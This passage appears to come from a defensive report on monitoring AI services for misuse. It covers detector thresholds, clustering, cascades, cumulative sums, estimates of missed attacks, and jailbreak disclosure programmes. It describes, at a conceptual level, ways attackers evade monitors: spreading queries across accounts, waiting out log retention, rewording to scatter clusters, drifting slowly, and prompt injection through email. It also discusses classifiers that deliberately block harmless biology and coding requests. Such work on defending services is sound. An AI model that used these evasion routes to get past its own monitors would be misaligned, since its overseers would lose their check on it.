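The researchers tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with two existing attacks. Both attacks always succeeded eventually, but one triggered an average of 288 detections per adversarial example and the other 6,377. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, a single adversarial example requires hundreds or thousands of accounts. The researchers then adapted the attacks to their detector, and the stealthiest of the more successful versions still triggered 97 detections. Even in its designers' own tests, then, the detector made attacks more expensive but did not prevent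 them.

A monitor that looks for a series of queries cannot detect an attacker who prepares the picture privately on a similar model and sends only the finished version. It also does not stop an attacker who is content with any error. The classifier in the experiment was right 92% of the time, so this attacker would need only about 13 ordinary pictures to get an error.

Similarity is a weaker signal for chatbots. As *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) points out, harmless users often send similar requests too, so the monitor must also judge whether a group of similar requests is harmful.

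Another approach is to collect each user's most suspicious messages, whether or not they resemble one another. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried this against attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. Their system uses a classifier's suspicion scores to choose up to 30 prompts per user, which a language model then reads together. They measured how often the monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. With Llama-3-70B as the reader, the score rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging each user's collected prompts. With a smaller model they trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

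Keeping the most suspicious prompts works better than keeping the most recent ones, because an attacker can send harmless prompts to push the suspicious ones out of a record of recent activity. Mixing in harmless prompts still raised the false positive rate considerably. The method also assumes the operator can trace all the prompts to one person, which may not be possible if an attacker uses several accounts.

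### Patterns across accounts

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to find patterns in very large numbers of conversations. A language model summarises each conversation, for instance by giving its topic without personal details. Another model turns the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries lie close together. Clio then groups the summaries with k-means, a standard method that starts with a set number of centres. It repeatedly assigns each summary to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its members, until the groups stop changing. A language model then gives each group a title and description and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

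In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. A run over 100,000 conversations costs about $49, so an operator can afford to repeat it often.

Clio is suited to detecting unforeseen attacks because analysts do not have to decide in advance what to look for. In one case it produced a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also ran Clio after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because it did not expect red-teaming to have found every risk.

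A person still has to notice that a cluster is suspicious, and Anthropic does not punish accounts automatically on the basis of clusters. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not help find a single case of extreme misuse, since one conversation does not form a pattern. The method also examines conversations after they happen, when an attack may already be over.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a campaign in which attackers used Claude's coding agent against thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic uncovered it by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) cite this campaign in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* and try to do something similar in real time.

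The monitor gives every request a suspicion score and places it in the nearest existing cluster, or opens a new cluster if none is close enough. This takes much less computation than comparing the request with every earlier one. When a cluster contains enough suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model checks the most suspicious ones together for signs that they belong to one attack. About 99% of traffic has almost no delay because the language model is seldom needed.

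The researchers hid simulated cyberattacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The new monitor caught 65.8% of the attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of the harmless conversations. A standard monitor, which scores one conversation at a time, caught 55% at the same false positive rate. With ten times as many harmless conversations as attacks, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87%, and the standard one caught 75%.

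That gain is modest, and it shrinks as harmless traffic grows, which is a problem for a large service. A false positive rate of 1.47% would also disrupt nearly 15,000 of every million harmless conversations. At that rate, the monitor seems better suited to choosing cases for review than to refusing requests by itself.

### Change over time

Malware authors keep changing their programs to avoid detection, so malware classifiers get worse with age. Researchers call this concept drift, a term that also covers harmless changes in the data. Published test results often hide this decline. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) traces the misleading results to two errors in experimental design. One is training on apps newer than the test apps, which gives the classifier knowledge of the future. The other is testing on an unrealistic share of malware.

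The extended *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malware. Classifiers were trained on the 2014 apps and tested on apps from the following four years. With both errors removed, the performance of well-known classifiers fell by up to 50%. An operator can run the same test on its own records by training on an early period and plotting the results for each later month.

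This test needs correct labels, which are hard to get in live use. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that the most common drift checks track the error rate, but true labels for malware usually arrive late. Labels can also be uncertain. Kan and colleagues counted an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they left out the roughly 9% in between.

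The alternative is to look for changes in the inputs. Transcend, the system that Barbero and colleagues refined, does this with the p-values described earlier. It quarantines an app with a low p-value, and a growing share of low p-values suggests that the whole classifier is ageing. The operator can then investigate or retrain before the missing labels arrive.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) reports that abrupt drift is the easiest kind to detect, while gradual and recurring drift require more sophisticated methods. A patient attacker may therefore avoid detection by changing tactics slowly. A targeted attack may also go unnoticed, because one malicious file among a million harmless ones barely changes the averages. Drift that is detected may have a harmless cause, such as a new version of Android.

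### Records of what an agent does

An agent's final answer leaves out most of what the agent did, so a monitor needs the whole sequence of steps, including the arguments and results of each tool call.

Giving a monitor longer records is not enough by itself. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites work by Hills and colleagues (2026), in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that just received more history missed the task, and only one that tracked the build-up of suspicious signs caught it.

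It also helps to record where data came from and where it went. When an agent forwards a user's tax documents after reading a malicious email, the tool call looks like any other sent message, but a record of data flows would show that private files went to an address that first appeared in a stranger's email. An alert on that combination works however the attacker words the instruction. CaMeL, which separates trusted requests from untrusted material, already tracks this information to block actions. An operator who cannot accept CaMeL's limits could track some of it and only raise alerts.

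Such alerts will have false positives, since people often want to send a file to someone who has just written to them. They will also miss influence that leaves no copied text. Software can match an address in a tool call with an address in an email, but it usually cannot determine which sentence caused the model to attach the file. A malicious email that only makes the agent's summary false may cause no unusual tool call.

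### Why published detectors have failed

The main objection to this kind of monitoring is that detectors have a poor record against attackers who know about them. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples and defeated them all. Florian Tramèr argued in 2022 that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. If he is right, spectacular detection results would imply a breakthrough in robust classification, and past experience suggests that a flawed test is more likely.

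Chen and colleagues (2019) designed their query-history detector partly because detectors that examine one input at a time had failed. They tested it against their own adaptive attacks and concluded that it withstood them. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) raised attack success from close to 0% to almost 100% against four detectors of this type, including the one by Chen and colleagues. Better tuning is unlikely to fix these detectors completely. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on detection for a broad class of such defences and show how detection trades off against false positives.

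This is strong evidence against relying on a detector as the only barrier, but weaker evidence against monitoring, because much depends on what happens after an alarm. A system that immediately blocks every suspicious query shows the attacker each time whether the query was detected, and a persistent attacker can learn from that. If the alarm goes quietly to a reviewer, the attacker learns much less. For a similar reason, Chen and colleagues suggested closing an account only after a random number of further queries. The attack continues in the meantime, however, so quiet review suits image queries better than an agent about to transfer money.

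Attackers who know the defence can still make mistakes. In 2026 Brown and colleagues gave six red-teamers full access to their monitor for two months. The red-teamers found real weaknesses, such as changes of vocabulary that scattered related requests across different clusters, and the researchers improved the design. But the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not built for, because people reused variants of the same attack in different sessions and under different accounts. It is unclear whether this will last, because the 2019 detector also passed its designers' tests and attackers have not yet had four years to work on the new monitor.

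### What combining signals repairs

The benefit of combining monitors depends on how much the attacks they miss overlap. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their misses are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues checked this on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Monitors that read internal activations and monitors that read text apparently each pick up something the other misses.

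Developers can also choose a second defense to cover attacks that a monitor misses. Chen and colleagues' detector cannot find an attack that needs only one query, so they paired it with a form of adversarial training aimed at those attacks. One monitor can also help correct another. Anthropic compared its safety classifiers with separate "concern" scores for clusters of conversations in Clio. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements revealed classifier errors. For example, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material and wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

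However, combining monitors does not remove blind spots that they share. Anthropic's probe and external classifier learned from similar examples under the same rules, so a kind of harm outside those rules may escape both. An adaptive attacker can also search for inputs that evade several monitors at once. This is harder than evading one, but the 1% estimate no longer applies, because the attacker is choosing inputs that both miss.

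The way an operator combines monitors also affects false alarms and missed attacks. If any of five monitors can raise an alarm and each wrongly flags 0.1% of traffic, together they may wrongly flag up to 0.5%. A cascade reduces false positives by running a second check on whatever the first stage flags, but an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. In Anthropic's final system, about 94.5% of traffic gets no check beyond the probe. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes testing safeguards both separately and together. Both are worth doing because separate tests can locate a weak component, while joint tests can reveal failures that appear only in combination.

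### What to log, and for how long

An operator can search for a pattern only in data it has kept. The records needed vary by signal, and some must be kept much longer than others.

| Signal | What to log | How long the records need to last |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual inputs | Input features, score, prediction and model version | Until an analyst has dealt with the case |
| Harmful results | Full input and output, with classifier scores | Until offline review and any investigation are complete |
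| Repeated queries | An encoding of each query, with its time and account | Longer than an attacker is willing to wait |
| Patterns across accounts | Summaries or encodings that authorised staff can link to accounts | As long as a coordinated campaign may last |
| Change over time | Dated inputs and predictions, with true labels added later | Months or years |
| Agent behaviour | Tool calls, arguments, results, permissions and the origin of data | Until investigators can reconstruct the incident |

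No single retention period suits all of these, but the likely length of an attack is a good starting point. Chen and colleagues consider an attacker who waits for old queries to expire. If an attack would set off d detections and the system keeps each query for t hours, avoiding every detection takes about d × t hours. For an attack that would set off 97 detections, that is more than a year with 100 hours of storage, or 97 days with 24 hours. These figures assume the weaker attacks of 2019, but longer storage still makes the attacker wait longer.

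Misuse can take just as long. Anthropic expects someone seeking a model's help with a weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so records that expire after seven days would not contain the whole attempt. Anthropic's safety policy calls for "any necessary retention of logs", which lets the company decide how long to keep them.

Storage is cheap. Chen and colleagues estimated that storing 100 hours of encodings for a user who sends 1,800 images a minute would cost $0.14 a month at 2019 prices. Privacy is a bigger concern, because people tell chatbots about their health, their work and their employers' business. Storing encodings instead of images reduces the exposure, but operators often need the full text of conversations to investigate a jailbreak or to search old conversations for a newly discovered one.

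Clio has several layers of privacy protection, but security work undermines them. In ordinary use, Clio leaves personal details out of the summaries, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model remove any cluster description that still contains private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Anthropic found no private information in the clusters. But these layers carry no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is a study of how to extract private information from such summaries.

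For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff link results to accounts. This seems hard to avoid, because a minimum cluster size would hide an attacker with only three accounts. But the privacy results for ordinary use therefore do not apply to security monitoring, where users' privacy depends on access controls and staff restraint.

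A reasonable compromise is to delete full text fairly soon, keep scores, encodings and tool-call records for longer, and preserve everything only for cases under investigation. The operator should also log who reads the records. Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic retains none of their data, and Clio excludes trusted organisations of this kind from its analysis. These customers have to keep and search their own logs if they want to detect a slow attack.

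## Setting alarm thresholds and estimating what the monitor misses

A monitor usually produces a score, and the operator must decide how high a score sets off an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless exchanges. The choice is harder than it appears in testing because attacks on a large service are so rare that even a very accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms.

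### Why most alarms are false

Take an invented service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are attacks. Its monitor catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. On a typical day it raises 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

Many people would overestimate the share of alarms that are real, because they think about how accurate the monitor is and forget how rare attacks are. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to software that watches computers for break-ins. In its example, a small site produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its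 alarms to be real.

Catching more attacks barely changes the share of alarms that are real. If the hypothetical monitor caught all 100 attacks instead of 95, it would raise only five more true alarms, compared with 10,000 false ones. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double that share.

If a person spends two minutes on each alarm, the service needs about 42 people working eight-hour days to find 95 attacks. These reviewers probably wouldn't stay alert, either. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and paper mills that suggest operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false, though nobody had run the same experiments in computer security.

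### Adding a second check

A cascade can remove most of these false alarms. For example, its second check might pass 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Attacks | Harmless exchanges | Share that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Passed by an independent second check | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |
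| Passed by a second check that repeats a fifth of the monitor's mistakes | about 86 | about 2,080 | 4% |

With an independent second check, reviewers see fewer than 200 cases a day and nearly half are real attacks, but the system misses nine more attacks.

*Agentic Security* (Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues, 2026) explains the gain with likelihood ratios. A check's likelihood ratio is the rate at which it flags attacks divided by the rate at which it flags harmless exchanges. The monitor's ratio is 0.95/0.001 = 950 and the second check's is 0.90/0.01 = 90. If the two make their mistakes independently, the ratios multiply to 85,500, which raises odds of 1 in 100,000 to nearly even.

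The last row of the table drops the assumption that the two checks make errors independently. The second check repeats 20% of the monitor's false alarms and lets through 1% of the rest. Of 10,000 false alarms, 2,080 remain, and most of the benefit disappears. This could easily happen if both checks are language models from the same family, since both will often flag the same harmless question from a chemistry student. Noumi and colleagues recommend a second check that differs in a way that matters, such as a model from another provider or a rule about a property that the first model can't fake. They count two prompts to the same model as a single detector that takes longer to run.

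The second check also needs an "undecided" result. Noumi and colleagues found that tools for scoring test attacks often record an error, a cut-off response or a half-compliant answer as a failed attack. Successful attacks are probably overrepresented among these cases. If the second check could not judge a fifth of the real attacks that reach it and labelled them harmless, the 86 would fall to about 68, with no record of the cause.

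Operators can combine the scores from both checks instead of letting the second veto the first. In Anthropic's production cascade, Cunningham and colleagues weight the low-compute probe's score at 0.55 and the slower classifier's at 0.45, so strong evidence from the probe still counts if the classifier is unsure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a cascade with two thresholds, which sends only the uncertain cases that score between them to a compute-intensive language model.

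### Choosing the threshold

*CT0* (2026) tested its fast classifier on 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, all worded to be difficult. Lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 raised the share of harmful requests caught from 88.9% to 95.5%, but it also raised the false positive rate from 6.7% to 16.2%.

An operator can choose the threshold by deciding on an acceptable false positive rate and working backwards. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a rule that needs only a set of labelled examples. Let n be the number of harmless examples and k the number that the monitor would flag at a given threshold. The operator picks the most sensitive threshold for which

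(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the acceptable rate. With ε = 0.1% and 9,999 harmless examples, the monitor may flag at most nine. On average, the false positive rate on new traffic then stays within 0.1%, as long as the new traffic resembles the examples.

The same method can limit the share of missed attacks, but only if the examples are attacks that resemble future ones. Unforeseen attacks break that condition, so an operator can promise a false positive rate with some confidence, but not a miss rate.

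Even the false positive rate can be badly underestimated if the examples are too tidy. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals, setting thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated collection of instructions. On harmless prompts from real chatbot users, one detector, MTK, had a false positive rate of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it was guarding. At those rates, the invented service would get 23,000 to 54,000 false alarms a day instead of 10,000.

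Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts largely fixed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed many more attacks. A simple probe on Llama-2 had caught an average of 95.4% of attacks across twelve families of jailbreak. It caught 70.5% with the corrected threshold, and only 36.3% at a 1% false positive rate. At that rate, none of the four detectors averaged more than 41.6% on any of the four models. These were small open models, but the attacks were published ones that weren't designed to evade the detectors, so the invented monitor's 95% catch rate at a 0.1% false positive rate is probably optimistic.

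A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks of one kind the monitor catches. At a false positive rate of 5.4%, MTK on Llama-2 caught 11.4% of attacks that add a specially chosen suffix to the request, but at a rate of 7.6% it caught all of them. The attacks' scores were bunched just below the first threshold.

### Adding up weak evidence over an account

Some attackers never send a message that is suspicious enough to raise an alarm by itself. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive while ignoring signals makes the monitor useless, and analyses policies that wait before responding. A standard way to wait sensibly is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. The operator keeps one running total for each account and updates it after every message:

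S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + ℓ_t), starting from S_0 = 0

Here ℓ_t is the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the evidence in message t is if the account is attacking than if it is harmless. The alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold b.

Suppose a sensitive filter marks 20% of an attacker's messages and 5% of everyone else's. A marked message adds log(0.20/0.05) ≈ 1.39 to the total, and an unmarked one adds log(0.80/0.95) ≈ −0.17. An attacker's total rises by about 0.14 per message on average, while an ordinary user's tends to fall back to zero. Without the floor at zero, an attacker could send 500 innocent messages first and start the attack with a total of about −47.

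Averaging an account's scores would not work as well. Thirty mildly suspicious messages have the same average as three, although they are much stronger evidence. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) proves that weighted averages are unsuitable for this purpose and instead combines the highest score with measures of how persistent and how varied the suspicious messages are. This method caught 90.8% of 588 attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.20% on about 10,000 harmless conversations. At that rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 120,000 false alarms.

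Raising the alarm threshold b makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream of random numbers whose average rises slightly after the 500th. With a threshold of 2, the cumulative sum detects the change 60 observations after it occurs. A threshold of 1 would detect the change sooner, but it gives a false alarm at observation 112.

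They also approximate the average delay. If the operator accepts one false alarm in every 1/α harmless messages, b should be log(1/α), and the delay is roughly log(1/α)/D, where D is the average rise per message during an attack (0.14 in the example).

| Harmless messages per false alarm | Threshold b | False alarms in 10 million messages | Average messages before an attacker is detected |
|---|---|---|---|
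| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10,000 | about 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 10 | about 99 |

Cutting false alarms by a factor of a thousand only doubles the detection delay. This is an excellent trade-off unless the attacker needs just 60 messages to succeed.

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin et al., 2026) found a similar trade-off with jailbreaks that build up over several turns of a conversation. The full detector, which includes a cumulative sum, warned an average of 1.11 turns before the model complied, with a false positive rate of 7.9%. Removing the cumulative sum made the warning earlier, at an average of 1.49 turns before compliance, but raised the false positive rate to 13.8%.

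### Why the ratio is hard to set for a new attack

The bottom half of the likelihood ratio describes harmless users, and an operator has plenty of data about them. The top half describes attackers, and for an unforeseen attack the operator has to guess. Wu and Yang (2016), in *Quickest Change Detection with Mismatched Post-Change Models*, worked out what a bad guess does. The guarantee on false alarms survives, because it depends only on harmless traffic. The delay grows to as much as

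log(1/α) / (D − M)

where M measures how far the real attack differs from the assumed one. A modest error does little damage, but if M is larger than D, the sum tends to fall even during an attack.

In the example, this happens even when the filter marks a new attacker's messages at twice the rate for ordinary users. If it marks 10% of them, the total falls by about 0.016 per message on average. Wu and Yang conclude that the expected delay in such cases is infinite. That seems too strong for a sum that restarts from zero, since a chance run of marked messages will eventually set off the alarm. A rough calculation puts the expected delay at about 2,000 messages with the higher threshold, which is still far too late for most purposes.

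Xie and colleagues describe two ways to avoid relying on a single guess. An operator can compare the data with a range of possible attacks and use the one that fits best, or take a weighted average over the range. Both usually need more computation and stored data than the simple running total. Neither can make up for a weak signal. Even a sum designed for exactly this attacker, with a 10% marking rate, would need about 670 messages to achieve the same false alarm rate.

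If the filter can't tell the attack from ordinary use at all, adding up its scores achieves nothing. In *Amplify, Don't Create*, Corll (2026) inserted malicious instructions into agents' work, each mild enough to stay below the alarm threshold. Adding up scores helped somewhat in code repository tasks, where some of the instructions had slightly raised scores. In a broader set of tasks, the detector gave malicious and harmless actions almost the same score, and no setting of the accumulator separated them. The two comparisons involved only four and three attacks, so the exact results mean little, but the explanation is convincing.

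### Blocking requests that are probably harmless

So far a false alarm has meant wasted work for a reviewer. If the filter blocks requests automatically, the cost falls on users, and it can make sense to block requests that are very likely harmless. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the damage from answering a harmful request and C the cost of refusing a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when

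p > C / (C + H)

If a missed attack does 10,000 times the damage of a wrongful refusal (H = 10,000C), the filter should block anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. By the same reasoning, even the first monitor in the invented example, with about 105 false alarms per attack, is good enough for automatic blocking if H is more than 105 times C.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this approach as a "safety margin". Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A weak jailbreak may get a request just past the edge of what the classifiers block, where requests are least likely to do harm, but a universal jailbreak gets past the whole margin.

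Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and expected users to find it frustrating. A classifier it added after an outside report flags additional harmless coding requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that at launch the company blocked nearly all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model, because the alternative was to delay the whole release by weeks or months. As a result, people with harmless questions, such as those about their own lab results, also lost access to the better model.

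In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut these biology diversions by about 85%. Unlike changing the threshold alone, improving the classifier can allow more harmless requests without letting through more harmful ones. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally catches harmful requests but gives no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much protection was lost, if any. Fable 5 still diverts questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it unusable for professional biology research.

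### Estimating the attacks that raised no alarm

In the invented example the monitor misses five attacks a day, but a real operator would not know that. Reading a random sample of the unflagged exchanges is impractical, because reviewers would have to read about two million to find one attack. The fact that 99.99995% of unflagged exchanges are harmless is not reassuring either, because the figure would be 99.999% with no monitor.

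An operator can estimate how many attacks the monitor misses by sending known attacks through test accounts, without telling the reviewers, and counting how many it flags. If it flags 190 out of 200, its catch rate is about 95%. Reviewers who have confirmed 95 real attacks can estimate the total as 95/0.95 = 100, with five missed. Because of sampling error alone, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%, so the monitor could have missed from three to nine attacks.

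The estimate goes wrong when real attacks differ from the planted ones. Suppose attackers start making 50 additional attacks a day with a new method, and the monitor catches only two of them. Reviewers now confirm 97 attacks and calculate a total of 97/0.95 ≈ 102, so they still believe they are missing five when they are missing 53.

A monitor's catch rate can vary widely between attacks. On the model Llama-3, Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK caught 95.6% of one jailbreak family and 0.2% of another at the same threshold. Of 850 harmful requests, MTK caught 96.9% without the attack's suffix and 0.7% with it. An operator who planted only plainly worded harmful requests would have wrongly concluded that the monitor catches nearly all attacks. Planted attacks should therefore cover many methods, with a separate catch rate for each.

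The other method compares two monitors that examine the same traffic, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and fishing again. Say monitor A finds 60 attacks, monitor B finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. B found half of A's attacks. If B finds half of all attacks, its 50 imply a total of 100:

N = (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the monitors found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different attacks, so they missed about 20.

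Reviewers have to confirm the attacks first. If A's list also contained 40 false alarms and B's contained 50 different ones, the formula would give (100 × 100)/30, or about 333 attacks. Both monitors must also run on all the traffic, or on the same random sample of it, so the second check in a cascade can't be one of them.

The calculation assumes that monitor B is equally likely to catch an attack whether or not monitor A catches it. In practice, both monitors tend to catch the obvious attacks and miss the subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If the monitors specialise in different attacks, the overlap is too small and the estimate is too high.

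Both monitors can miss a new attack. If attackers in this example added 100 attacks that neither monitor could detect, the numbers in the formula would not change. The operator would still estimate 20 missed attacks when the true number was 120.

Tehabsim and colleagues found a case like this on Llama-2. At a 1% false positive rate, all four detectors that read internal signals missed every suffix attack, so comparing any two of them would not have revealed the attacks. A much simpler monitor, which measures how improbable the text is under a language model, caught all of them. But it caught only 17.1% of attacks on average across the twelve attack families, because it does badly against attacks written in fluent prose.

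Operators do better to compare monitors that use different kinds of evidence, and to treat the resulting estimate of missed attacks as a likely minimum. Suppose the estimate for one week was 20 missed attacks, and a later search of that week's logs for a newly discovered attack finds 40 cases. The method underestimated the misses, at least for that kind of attack.

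## Learning of attacks from outside researchers and other developers

When every monitor misses a new attack, the operator's own data may show no sign of it. The first warning may then come from outside the company, such as from a researcher who has found a jailbreak or a competitor that has suffered the same attack. Whether the warning leads to a fix depends a good deal on how easily the researcher or competitor can reach the right team and what agreements they must sign first.

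### Why outsiders find different attacks

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot find every critical flaw in their systems, especially when people use them in settings nobody considered during development. Outside researchers bring different expertise and methods, and there are many more of them. For example, AISI's testers found more jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 despite OpenAI's enormous automated search for them.

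Outsiders have information that a monitor lacks. A monitor has to infer an attack from traffic, while the person who built the attack already knows that it works. If that person built it on a competitor's model, it will have left no trace in the operator's logs.

Some companies seek out people who find attacks. Anthropic pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks. Gray Swan relaunched its public red-teaming contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

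### How a report becomes a fix

Software companies usually handle reports through coordinated disclosure. The researcher reports a flaw privately, the developer gets time to fix it, and the researcher then publishes. According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), this waiting period, or embargo, traditionally lasted a few months, and researchers could still privately warn other affected companies during it. AI developers have borrowed parts of this procedure, but most of the steps are harder with a jailbreak.

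The first step is receiving the report. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers ordinary software flaws, Anthropic asks for technical details and steps to reproduce the problem, and promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. For a jailbreak, the developer also needs to know the model version and whether the researcher used the website, the API (the interface for other software) or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text. Just two ask whether the researcher has already published the attack or is about to, although recipients consider this critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

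Next, the developer tries to reproduce the attack, but the same prompt can produce different answers on different attempts. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that when staff can't reproduce an attack, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works about once in a hundred tries. In that last case, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, compared with five for an attack that works half the time.

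OpenAI (2026) published a rule in March that its Safety Bug Bounty accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. The rule saves staff time but excludes some dangerous attacks. An instruction hidden in a web page that works 5% of the time would hijack about 50 of every 1,000 agents that read the page.

One attack often works on several companies' models, so the other affected developers need to be told. Anthropic's policy asks researchers to send a separate report to each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share the reports they receive with competitors.

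Blocking a reported jailbreak may stop only that wording and a few similar ones, whereas a software patch normally corrects a specific piece of code. AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had just blocked. Publishing a blocked attack can help someone find a variant that still works, so it is hard to decide when an embargo should end. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Such tests show whether an old attack has started working again but can miss new variants, so OpenAI also ran a new automated search.

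The dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows why developers need the evidence early. The US government suspended access to the model within days of its launch because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic said at the time that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for their concern. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

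Anthropic later examined the evidence with the government and partners including Amazon. The report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested, including models from OpenAI and Moonshot, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the finding was minor. Still, it is hard to determine how serious a jailbreak is, or confirm a fix, when the developer has to guess which report it is answering.

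### Where researchers can report a jailbreak

Many developers run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Most were designed for software flaws, and of the five companies below, only Anthropic and OpenAI pay for jailbreaks.

| Channel | What it accepts | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats, from accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 |
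| Anthropic's public form | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats | None mentioned |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Jailbreaks for cyber misuse | None |
| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks for biological threats, from accepted applicants | $50,000 |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection and other harm involving agents, but not jailbreaks | Yes |
| Google's AI bounty | Attacks that change a victim's account or leak data, but not jailbreaks | Up to $30,000 |
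| Meta's bounty | Privacy and security flaws, but not jailbreaks | Yes |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | None mentioned |

The two bounties for biological jailbreaks have strict confidentiality terms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it, but they need Anthropic's consent to reveal any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI (2026) also requires an NDA for its Bio Bounty, which became an ongoing private programme in July. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote OpenAI's terms as covering "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

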